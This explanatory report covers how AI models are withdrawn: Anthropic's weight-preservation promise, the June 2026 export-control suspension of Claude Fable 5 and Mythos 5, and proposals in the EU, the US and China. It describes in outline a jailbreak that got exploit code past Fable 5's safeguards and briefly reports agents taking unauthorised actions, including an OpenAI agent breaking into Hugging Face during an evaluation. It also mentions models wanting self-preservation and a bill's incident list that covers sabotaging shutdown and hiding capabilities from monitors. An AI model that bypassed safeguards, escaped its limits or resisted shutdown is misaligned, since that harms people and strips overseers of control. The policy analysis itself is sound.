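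The promise costs little and keeps options open, so it is worth making even if models have no welfare. Its effect on their behaviour is less certain, because a model would have to know about the promise, believe it and care whether its weights survived in storage. Anthropic presented no test showing that the promise reduces harmful behaviour. One commenter in *Anthropic commits to model weight preservation*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, suggested restarting old models from time to time because that would do more to satisfy a wish for self-preservation. The promise includes no exception for a model that proves too dangerous to store and doesn't settle who would get the weights if the company failed.

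Claude Opus 3 was the first model to go through the full process. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, the company retired it on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to paying users of its app and, on request, to developers. This is closer to a restriction than a retirement. Anthropic also gave the model a newsletter because it had asked in its interview for somewhere to share its reflections. Staff review the essays before posting them but don't edit them.

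Anthropic chose Opus 3 partly because users and researchers were unusually fond of it, and did not commit to doing the same for other models. It says the cost of keeping models available rises roughly in proportion to their number. Another commenter on LessWrong questioned this, pointing out that OpenAI offered around a hundred models through its API. Anthropic retired six more models between February and August 2026. It hopes to make past models available again but has not set a date.

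## The ordered suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic took Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 out of service in June 2026 because the US government had ordered it to keep foreign nationals from using them. Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI, by contrast, withdrew Tay, the Galactica demo and GPT-4o voluntarily. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes the order as the government's first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model. The suspension lasted less than three weeks, and officials have said little in public about the evidence behind the order.

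### From release to shutdown

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted organisations. Before the launch, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private testers and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government of the release several times and heard no objection.

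Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon called administration officials about it on Thursday night. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. On Friday, according to one official, the administration spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government phoned at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both products down because of a "national security threat", without providing details.

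Anthropic left the models running. At 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable 5.

Lutnick's letter required Anthropic, "until further notice", to obtain a licence before giving any "foreign person" access to either model, anywhere in the world. He threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

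### How the licence requirement worked

Export controls limit what companies may send abroad, mainly to keep technology with military uses from adversaries. The US rules, called the Export Administration Regulations, cover intangible "technology" as well as goods such as chips. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers them under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018.

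Under the *deemed export* rule, a company can export controlled technology without sending anything abroad. If it reveals the technology to a foreigner who is in the United States, the law treats this as an export to the country the foreigner comes from. For example, a company in San Francisco that shows a French engineer a controlled chip design has exported the design to France. US citizens and lawful permanent residents don't count as foreign persons.

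BIS normally introduces a new control by publishing a rule. It can also use an *"is informed" letter* to tell a company privately that it now needs a licence for a certain kind of transaction. The requirement applies at once, with no period for public comment. Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. But the letter to Anthropic covered nearly everyone who wasn't American.

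### Why everyone lost access

The order allowed Americans to keep using both models, but Anthropic says it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. R Street, a think tank critical of the order, points out that people open accounts with an email address, not a passport. An internet address shows roughly where a user is, unless the user disguises it, but it can't be used to tell whether an engineer in San Francisco is an American citizen. Anthropic might have built identity checks in a few months, but it had only a few hours and each mistake could have been an offence, so it shut out everyone.

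Mythos 5 had far fewer users, all from organisations that Anthropic had approved. But those organisations employ foreign nationals, and Anthropic's own foreign staff also lost access. Rozenshtein warned that barring them could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. Allied governments got no exception, and President Trump refused the British prime minister's request for one, according to Gizmodo.

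### What the jailbreak showed

According to Anthropic, the technique was essentially to ask Fable 5 to read a body of code and fix any flaws. The model identified some minor flaws that were already known, and in one case it also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic mentioned this exploit code in its account of 30 June but not in its statement on the day of the order. After finding that weaker models could do the same, Anthropic concluded that the bypass had allowed only routine defensive work and had exposed no ability unique to Mythos 5.

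David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, described a much more serious problem. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), he said a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had bypassed the barrier between Fable 5 and the full hacking abilities of Mythos. Sacks said the administration asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and reluctantly imposed the controls after he refused. A person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the government would not have issued the order if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or paused access instead of dismissing it as isolated.

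Amazon has neither confirmed nor denied these accounts. Its spokesperson said only that governments often ask the company about security risks and that it doesn't discuss the details.

The best outside evidence comes from two security experts. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her. She said the researchers had found flaws by asking what any defender would ask, and she called on the department to lift the controls. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, spoke to technical staff involved in the dispute and said the findings didn't appear unique to Anthropic's models, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter he organised against the order. The administration responded to one researcher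 who had helped Anthropic assess the report by calling them a "radical Democrat", which didn't address the technical point.

Moussouris and Stamos support Anthropic's account of what Amazon's examples contained, but the examples do not show how far the same technique could have gone. It might have produced ordinary results on ordinary code and still have worked on tasks that only a Mythos-class model can do. To find out, testers would have to try it on problems that weaker models fail, such as the Firefox flaws that Mythos Preview could exploit and Opus 4.6 almost never could. Anthropic's published comparison covers only the flaws in Amazon's report, and officials have not described any test of their own.

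Concern about harder tasks would also explain why the government left OpenAI's GPT-5.5 alone. An administration official told Axios that other models weren't national security threats because they didn't surpass the bar Mythos had set. On that view, GPT-5.5's ability to reproduce Amazon's examples hardly mattered, but any weakness in Fable 5's safeguards was alarming because there was a stronger model behind them.

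There may also have been a second reason, though the evidence for it comes from one unnamed source. A person familiar with the matter told Semafor that the White House acted partly because it suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that the White House had not raised this in their conversations about the jailbreak, and that the company blocks access from China. The suspicion would explain why the order restricted only foreigners, even though a jailbreak is just as dangerous in the hands of an American criminal. It would also explain why the order covered Mythos 5, whose customers already had the abilities that Fable 5's safeguards restricted and so gained nothing new from the jailbreak.

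Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, gave the fullest official account in July, when he testified to a House committee. He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. S&P Global (2026) reports that when members asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said such assessments were the job of another part of the Commerce Department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He would neither confirm nor deny that Amazon's chief executive had contacted the White House beforehand.

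### The repair and the return

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on Monday 15 June, and intense daily talks followed, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. On 26 June Lutnick let a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees, use Mythos 5 again, and restored access for Anthropic's foreign staff. He reserved the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

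Mythos 5, the less protected product, therefore came back first. That was reasonable, because the government could vet a few organisations individually but could not vet Fable 5's users. Approving whole organisations also meant that Anthropic no longer had to check each employee's nationality.

Anthropic added the new classifier to Fable 5. Anthropic says it blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, but it also produces more false alarms. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, a DeepLearning.AI article, reports that after the model returned, some users found coding more restricted and couldn't get answers to basic biology questions. Moussouris had predicted in June that any fix would make the model less useful to defenders.

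CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". That verdict and the 99% figure rest on the company's word. If Anthropic has reported CAISI's view accurately, that view is awkward for the government, because it covers the safeguards in place on the day of the order.

Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June. He cited BIS's evaluation of the "diversion risks" (the risk that the technology would reach people who shouldn't have it), according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had promised in return to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. Lutnick said he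 could reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic broke these promises or circumstances changed. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services on 1 July and to other companies' clouds soon afterwards.

### Is using a model an export?

Whether Commerce had the authority to issue its order depends largely on whether using a model from abroad counts as an export. Someone who asks Fable 5 a question from Toronto receives an answer, but the model stays on a server.

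Rozenshtein, a law professor, considers the government's authority plausible. The argument is easiest to make for the model weights, because they are the technology itself and sending a copy abroad would be an export in the ordinary sense. But users never receive the weights, so a control on the weights would affect only the foreign employees who work with them.

A better argument for applying the regulations to users relies on the model's answers. The regulations define technology as information necessary for the "development" or "use" of controlled items, which include some software for cyberattacks. An answer that explained how to build such software might qualify, and the user certainly receives it. This would justify controlling particular answers, but to justify a ban on all foreign access, Commerce would also have to show that Anthropic's filters couldn't be trusted to stop dangerous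 answers, which the two sides dispute.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the order harder to defend. It notes that Lutnick's letter restricted the models themselves and didn't mention individual answers. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology, and BIS explained in 2016 that potential access is not a release, because it doesn't reveal the underlying technology. A Fable 5 user sees neither the weights nor the source code. BIS has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations.

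Commerce could reply that a foreign laboratory can copy much of a model's ability by distillation, which means training its own model on the first model's answers. Anthropic itself has complained of this. The essay compares distillation with reverse engineering a program's source code from its *object code*, the form a computer runs. Engineers can sometimes do this, but the deemed export rule still excludes object code. The comparison is legally sound but may understate the danger, since distilling a skill can take surprisingly few examples. That is a reason for Congress to change the rule, but it doesn't show that the present rule covers a chatbot.

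The provisions Lutnick cited are also an odd fit for the order. One concerns military-intelligence uses by a defined group of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but the order also covered Canadians and Britons. The letter did not identify which military-intelligence use the models would serve. Another provision lets agencies place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Four House members, two from each party, asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice process in the same part of the statute. Their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026), also requested the technical evaluations behind the order. Kessler later testified that the order had not gone through an interagency review and that an "is informed" letter didn't require one.

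Congress's actions count against the broad reading. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely, but the bill has not become law. Rozenshtein observes that the House thought the bill was necessary because export controls had not traditionally applied to software used over the internet.

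The practical case for the order is stronger than the textual one. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, Loveless, an export lawyer, argues that if officials believed a jailbreak could give foreigners dangerous hacking abilities, the cautious course was to stop the export first and settle the technical merits later. Just Security's article criticises the order's secrecy and the decision to single out one company, but concedes that Commerce may have no other tool unless the government is willing to adopt broader AI safety rules. Ten days earlier, though, the president had signed an executive order that, according to R Street, explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing for leading models.

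### No ruling, and a new chip rule

No court decided whether the order was lawful. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a California company that makes software for lawyers, sued the government because its developers in Canada had lost access. It asked a federal court to set the order aside, according to NDTV's *Legal Tech Firm Sues US Over Order Limiting Foreign Access*. Legion argued that the government had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act, among other laws (MLex, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5*, 2026). The company dropped the case after Commerce withdrew the order (Sawicki, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*, 2026).

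Courts have ruled in a different dispute, over the Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk. In August a federal judge found that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for its criticism (Huamani, 2026, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*). Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD* reports that a divided appeals court sided with the Pentagon in a separate case in September. Some observers suspected that the export order was part of the same quarrel, and the defence secretary publicly celebrated the order. Sacks denied any connection. Neither ruling concerned Lutnick's motives or legal authority.

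The rule BIS issued in November on Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips doesn't cover people who put questions to a model. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) questions whether BIS has the authority for all of it, because the bureau had previously advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to export rules. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the rule formally removed a Biden-era control on model weights that the government had already decided not to enforce. The rule also gave BIS another power to send "is informed" letters. The legal question from June is therefore still open, and BIS could try the same approach again. Kessler told Congress that companies now know the bureau has "tools" at its disposal if they don't cooperate voluntarily before a release.

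### How well it worked as a withdrawal

Users lost Fable 5 about a day after Amazon's call, whereas the FDA took four years to withdraw Makena. If the technique had unlocked the model's full hacking ability, even a few days' delay could have caused serious harm, so a brief suspension on incomplete evidence was defensible. The suspension became harder to defend as the days passed. Government testers could have run Amazon's technique on harder problems over a weekend, but Fable 5 stayed off for more than two weeks.

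How much harm the suspension averted depends on what that missing test would have shown. If Anthropic was right that attackers could get the same help from GPT-5.5, withdrawing Fable 5 achieved almost nothing. The benefit might have been large if officials were right that the technique could reach abilities no other public model had, because few attackers would have had a substitute.

Whichever was true, the suspension was poorly targeted. It took Fable 5 away from people who used it for writing or medicine, and Mythos 5 away from security teams that were repairing flaws. Anthropic could instead have sent every request to examine code for flaws to Opus 4.8 until the new classifier was ready, and kept the rest of the service running. The dispute ended with filtering anyway. Export law gave officials no direct way to order such a filter, but they say they first asked for a fix. If so, Anthropic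 deserves part of the blame, because it could have offered a temporary block on Friday afternoon.

Anthropic had little chance to reply. On the evening of the order, the company said it had so far received only verbal evidence. The government often can't hold a hearing before issuing an emergency order, but it can hold one soon afterwards, led by someone who didn't issue the order. Here the Commerce Department imposed the controls, judged the repair and decided when to lift them.

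The order's biggest failing was the lack of an exit condition. Lutnick's letter explained how to apply for a licence but not what would end the restriction. Sacks said publicly that patching the jailbreak would be enough, but the final terms included cooperation on future models, which was unrelated to a flaw in Fable 5. California's regulator, by comparison, told Cruise what it had to do to regain its permits. An end date would also have helped. If the order had lapsed after a week unless Commerce renewed it with written reasons, officials would have had to produce their evidence or let the model return.

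Customers couldn't judge whether to wait or switch suppliers. Those who went back to Fable 5 in July still didn't know what kind of jailbreak would lead to another shutdown.

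## Who decides: companies, regulators, legislatures and courts

Developers make nearly all decisions to withdraw unsafe AI models. The US Congress has never passed a law for withdrawing them, so the Commerce Department used export law against Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Members of Congress have proposed several ways for officials to block or shut down a model. The European Union has been able to enforce requests for withdrawal since August 2026.

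### Inside the company

The chief executive usually makes the final decision. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a group of safety staff advises, the chief executive or a delegate decides, and the board can reverse the decision. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives the decision to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the policy. They approve a report on the risks of the company's models every three to six months, along with any plans that depend on it.

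If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely because competitors' models already pose similar risks, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect the company's public mission, must also approve. This extra check is sensible because any supplier can use that argument to excuse itself. A commenter in *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit*, a discussion on LessWrong, doubts that the Trust is a meaningful check in practice. According to Anthropic, the Trust has been able since April 2026 to request an outside review of a risk report and approve the choice of reviewers, but a review alone cannot block a decision.

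Anthropic's best-known pledge, made in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in 2023, was to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Eleven other companies later adopted similar policies, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic dropped the commitment in February 2026. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reports. The company argues that if only the careful developers paused, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

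Anthropic replaced it with a narrower promise to delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise applies only if Anthropic has a model that could do the work of its entire research staff or that doubles the pace of AI progress, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. The promise therefore applies when waiting harms the company least, and Anthropic judges for itself whether it is ahead. In other cases, the company may pause but has no duty to.

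Little of this is legally binding, because Anthropic uses a separate document to comply with California's SB 53. thezvi complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the company has written one policy for the law and another "for real". Anthropic's board can change the "for real" policy after consulting the Trust.

Even so, Anthropic has held back several times since it dropped the pledge. In August 2026 it said it had no plans to release an internal model that appeared stronger than Mythos, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company also paused training some unreleased models for several weeks after its models took unauthorised actions. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had paused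 the general release of new advanced models. The pause will last until Anthropic has better internal systems for flagging harmful use, according to Crossmap News' *Anthropic pauses widespread release of new advanced AI models* (2026).

None of these decisions took a model away from customers. The delay to training leaves the current models available (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). Amodei called the delays costly, but Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after his announcement, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). The company had been listed for eleven days. Its investors might react differently if it withdrew a product that was already earning money.

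The argument for letting the developer decide is that its staff know how the model works, see the usage records and can switch it off within minutes. Amodei also thinks a careful company can improve its rivals. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says that after recruits told other companies they had chosen Anthropic for a particular safety practice, those companies became much more interested in it. Rivals may have less reason to copy a withdrawal that loses customers. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei began calling for a slower pace, and objects to letting the industry police itself. Amodei largely agrees with that objection. He wants the authorities to be able to block the release, training or internal use of a dangerous model under a defined procedure, according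 to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

### The European Union's Article 93

The EU's AI Act of 2024 gives the European Commission powers over general-purpose models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude. The Commission has been able to use these powers since 2 August 2026. If its AI Office suspects that a model can help people attack power grids, the procedure could have four steps.

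1. **Evaluation.** Under Article 92, the AI Office can test the model itself or appoint independent experts. It can demand access through an API or by other technical means, including access to source code. A warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists is one reason to begin.
2. **Structured dialogue.** The Office may discuss its concerns with the developer before it requests any measure. It doesn't have to.
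3. **Binding commitments.** If the developer of a model with *systemic risk* (roughly, one powerful enough to cause large-scale harm across the EU) offers to reduce the danger, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and close the matter.
4. **Request.** Otherwise the Commission can ask the developer to comply with its basic duties, to reduce the risk, or to "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model", in the words of the European Commission's *Article 93*.

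A developer that ignores a request from the European Commission risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €30 billion, the maximum is €900 million. The developer normally has at least ten working days to respond before the Commission acts, though the Commission can shorten this in an emergency. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

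The Commission can demand measures to reduce a risk only after an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk. Withdrawal is more drastic, but Article 93 requires only that a request for it be "necessary and appropriate". The Commission would be unwise to skip the evaluation, since EU law requires measures to be proportionate in any case, but the text arguably allows it to.

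The Act also defines withdrawal and recall only for an AI *system*, meaning the finished product, and not for a model. Withdrawal is any measure that aims to stop a system in the supply chain from being made available on the market. Recall is any measure that aims to get back a system that organisations already have, take it out of service or disable it. For a model that runs only on the developer's servers, the two are nearly the same, because switching it off does both. If the weights are open, the developer can withdraw the model by taking down its download page but cannot recall it. The Commission could still ask for a recall, and the dispute would then be about how much effort the developer has to make.

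In Article 93's first four months, the Commission doesn't appear to have announced any use of it. The power may still influence developers in private, since a company that expects a request has a reason to offer commitments first.

### What US agencies can do now

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on the security of advanced AI. It told agencies to design a scheme in which developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. According to MeriTalk, taking part is voluntary, and the order states that it doesn't authorise mandatory licences or permits. If testers find something alarming, they can warn the developer, but the order gives them no way to stop the release.

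The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. In several settlements, it has made companies delete models along with the data used to build them, a remedy lawyers call *algorithmic disgorgement*.

- **Everalbum** ran an app for storing photos. The FTC alleged that it had misled people about its use of face recognition and had kept the photos of users who closed their accounts. In 2021 the company agreed to delete the models and algorithms it had developed with users' pictures.
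- **WW**, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary **Kurbo** offered a weight-loss app to children. In 2022 they agreed to pay $1.5 million and destroy any algorithms derived from data they had collected from children under 13 without their parents' consent.
- **Rite Aid**, a chain of pharmacies, used face recognition to look for shoplifters, and the FTC said it had wrongly accused customers. In 2023 the company agreed to stop using the technology for surveillance for five years. It also had to delete the images and any algorithms developed from them, and tell other companies that held them to do the same.

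These orders applied to the model itself, unlike a suspension or a filter. But they punished companies for how they had gathered or used personal data, and a model can be very dangerous even if its developer handled personal data properly. The models were also small and built for one purpose. Deleting a leading general-purpose model because a tiny part of its training data was unlawful would destroy far more value, and a judge might find it disproportionate. All three cases ended in settlements, so no court decided how far the FTC's power to order deletion extends. The FTC's most plausible case against a dangerous AI model is probably one for deception, if the developer has made false claims about the model's safety.

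### Bills before Congress

Two bills and a Senate draft would give officials powers that the executive order leaves out.

| Measure | When officials could act | What they could do | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order | When a developer volunteers a model | Test it for up to 30 days | Signed on 2 June |
| AI Kill Switch Act | After a serious incident | Order the developer to limit or shut down the model | In a House committee since July |
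| American AI Security Act | Before a first release or a substantial change | Review the model for 30 to 60 days and set conditions | In two House committees since November |
| Senate draft | Before release | Block models judged unsafe | Still under negotiation when last reported, in September |

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) is the only one aimed directly at models already in use. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July. It would cover systems whose training used more than $100 million worth of computing, if the company offers them to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. These companies would have to be able to stop a model from running, cut off particular users and shut the whole system down. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) would write the detailed rules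 and would also have to consider milder steps, such as slowing the model, disabling one capability or moving users to an earlier version. These steps are similar to those O'Brien and colleagues proposed in 2023.

DHS could issue an emergency order once it found that a "covered incident" had occurred. The bill lists four kinds:

- someone or something sabotages a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
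- the system does something its developer or operator didn't intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage;
- the system hides a capability, intention or action from the software that monitors it;
- the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

The developer would have to obey the order as soon as practicable, tell its users, and preserve the weights so investigators could examine the model later. It would have 48 hours to ask DHS to reconsider, but the order would stay in force meanwhile, and the request would fail automatically if DHS didn't answer within five days. The developer could also ask a federal appeals court in Washington to review the order.

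Defying an order could bring a penalty of up to $20 million a day. A company that earns $500 million a year from AI takes in about $1.4 million a day, so the maximum penalty would be ruinous. A company that earns $30 billion a year takes in about $82 million a day and might decide it was cheaper to pay than to comply. DHS could then ask the attorney general to seek a court order.

The list of incidents is too narrow because DHS has to find that an incident *has occurred*. A jailbreak that researchers reported before anyone misused it would not qualify, so the bill would probably not have applied to Fable 5 in June. The list is also too broad because its fourth category has no minimum level of harm. That category includes a model that ignores an instruction in any "high-stakes context", which could describe an ordinary mistake by a hospital's scheduling software.

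The bill also has a gap around testing. Two days before Lieu and Moran introduced it, OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face during an internal evaluation. Broadband Breakfast points out that the bill excludes incidents in structured testing and covers systems offered to others, whereas OpenAI had not released one of the models involved. Lawyers could argue that an agent that has escaped is no longer in a controlled test, but Congress could settle the question by stating this in the bill.

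The American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November by Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to a powerful model before releasing it or substantially changing it. Developers would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations. The agency would have 30 days, with a possible 30 more. If it missed the deadline, the developer could go ahead, so a shortage of testers would make release more likely. The rule on changes could also delay urgent repairs. If a developer found a dangerous fault in a released model and retrained it, the repaired version might have to wait up to 60 days for approval while people kept using the faulty one. Regulators writing the detailed rules should exempt such repairs.

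Senate negotiators want developers to have a legal duty to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Their proposal would let the government block unsafe models, and a company could challenge a blocked release in federal court. The negotiators had published no text by mid-September and were still discussing how much power the government should have.

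Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends in early January will expire, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Lieu wants a vote on the Kill Switch Act before then. If it fails, he will have a second chance, because Democrats won both chambers in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026) and he joins the House leadership in January.

### China's power to suspend a service

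Chinese regulators can already order providers to suspend AI services. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Under Article 14, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop producing and transmitting it, report it to the authorities, and correct the cause, for example by retraining the model. Under Article 21, regulators can warn a provider and order it to fix a violation by a deadline. If the provider refuses, or the violation is serious, they can order it to suspend the service. Article 20 lets the national internet regulator arrange technical measures, such as blocking, against foreign services that break the rules.

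Officials can use these powers without waiting for deaths or large losses. But the Measures mainly regulate content, and they prohibit anything that incites people to subvert state power. Officials could therefore use the same article to suspend a chatbot for explaining how to make a weapon or for criticising the government. The Measures also exclude models that a company develops but doesn't offer to the public in China, so regulators can't use them to withdraw a model that is used only internally.

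### Comparing the decision-makers

Each candidate is strong where another is weak.

| | Expertise | Speed | Independence | Accountability | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Highest | Minutes to hours | Low, because withdrawal costs it revenue | Mostly to its owners and customers | Every copy it hosts, worldwide |
| Regulator | Depends on its staff and access | Days with emergency powers, often years without | Independent of the company, but not always of politicians | To courts and the legislature | All companies under its jurisdiction |
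| Legislature | Low on technical detail | Months to years | Independent of any one company, but open to lobbying | To voters | Everyone the law covers |
| Court | Depends on the evidence before it | Days for an emergency order, years for a final judgment | High | Published reasons and appeals | Mainly the parties to the case |

Speed matters most in the first hours, so the developer should normally act first. But it shouldn't have the final say, because it loses money every day a capability is suspended and holds most of the evidence. A regulator with its own testers and direct access to models could check the developer's judgement within days. Without those, it would depend on the developer's account, as California's regulator depended on Cruise's.

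Legislatures are badly placed to judge particular models, but they can decide what evidence justifies a withdrawal order and who reviews it. If they order a withdrawal themselves, they still depend on the executive to carry it out. Congress has occasionally targeted a single product, as in April 2024, when it passed a law to ban TikTok unless the app's Chinese owner sold it within about nine months. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025, but days later President Trump told officials not to enforce it, and he repeatedly extended the delay.

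Courts are the most independent, but they act only when someone brings a case, usually after harm. They are better at checking whether an official had lawful grounds for an order than at discovering that a model is dangerous. Lawsuits can still make developers more careful. Amodei wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they have complied with every AI law. Without that liability, an agency's approval would protect a developer that had noticed a danger the agency missed.

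### Arguments over a shutdown power

**Emergency orders.** Supporters of the Kill Switch Act, such as Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, argue that no current statute guarantees that a company can shut down a system that is no longer under human control (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises critics' concern about businesses that depend on the affected model. A mistaken order could do more damage than the fault that prompted it, especially if hospitals or power companies use the model. The supporters' best reply is that DHS can choose a milder measure and that the bill requires its orders to be proportionate. That helps only if developers have built and tested the milder measures in advance. The bill also sets no end date for an order, a flaw it shares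 with Lutnick's letter to Anthropic.

The bill is right to keep the order in force during an appeal, because otherwise a developer could keep a dangerous model running just by filing one. But the first appeal goes to the department that issued the order, which is a weakness. A separate panel with technical staff and security clearances could hear it in the same five days. US judges already examine classified evidence in private, which weakens any government objection that it can't show secret evidence to outsiders.

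If officials order a company to shut down a model and the order turns out to be baseless, it seems unfair for the company to bear the whole loss. A week's shutdown would cost a company that earns $30 billion a year from one model about $575 million in revenue. The possibility of compensation might also make officials more careful and companies readier to cooperate. Others argue that nobody has a right to sell a dangerous product, and that officials who fear a huge bill may hesitate in a real emergency. American law mostly follows the second view. In 1928 the Supreme Court let Virginia destroy a landowner's cedar trees, which carried a disease that threatened nearby apple orchards, without paying for their value. A compromise would compensate a developer only if a reviewer found that officials had lacked reasonable evidence. There is a better argument for helping customers such as hospitals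 and small firms with the cost of switching, because they did nothing wrong whether or not the order was justified.

An official with the power to suspend a model could threaten to do so because its answers embarrassed the government, or to help a competitor. The August ruling against the Pentagon for punishing Anthropic makes this worry plausible. The entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam complains that Amodei says much about controlling AI but nothing about controlling the officials who would hold the kill switch, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

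The best reply is that officials already have powers they can abuse, and a dedicated law would limit them more than export rules did. The Kill Switch Act would require DHS to report every order to Congress, which Commerce didn't have to do. However, broad definitions would weaken such limits, and the bill's loss-of-control category could cover almost any misbehaving model. Congress should add a minimum level of harm, require DHS to publish its reasons as far as secrecy allows, and let the courts overturn orders issued for purposes other than the law's own.

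Le Pogam also says that rules only rich companies can afford to follow will protect those companies from new rivals. The bill mostly avoids this by exempting any company that earns less than $500 million a year, but a small company can also release a dangerous model.

**Withdrawal in one country.** Channels TV reports that US officials and technology executives have repeatedly argued that slowing down would give China a decisive advantage. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. But withdrawing a model from customers doesn't stop its developer from doing research, and vetted security agencies could go on using it. Even if a one-month suspension delayed the developer's next model by a month, it would use up a twelfth to a sixth of that lead.

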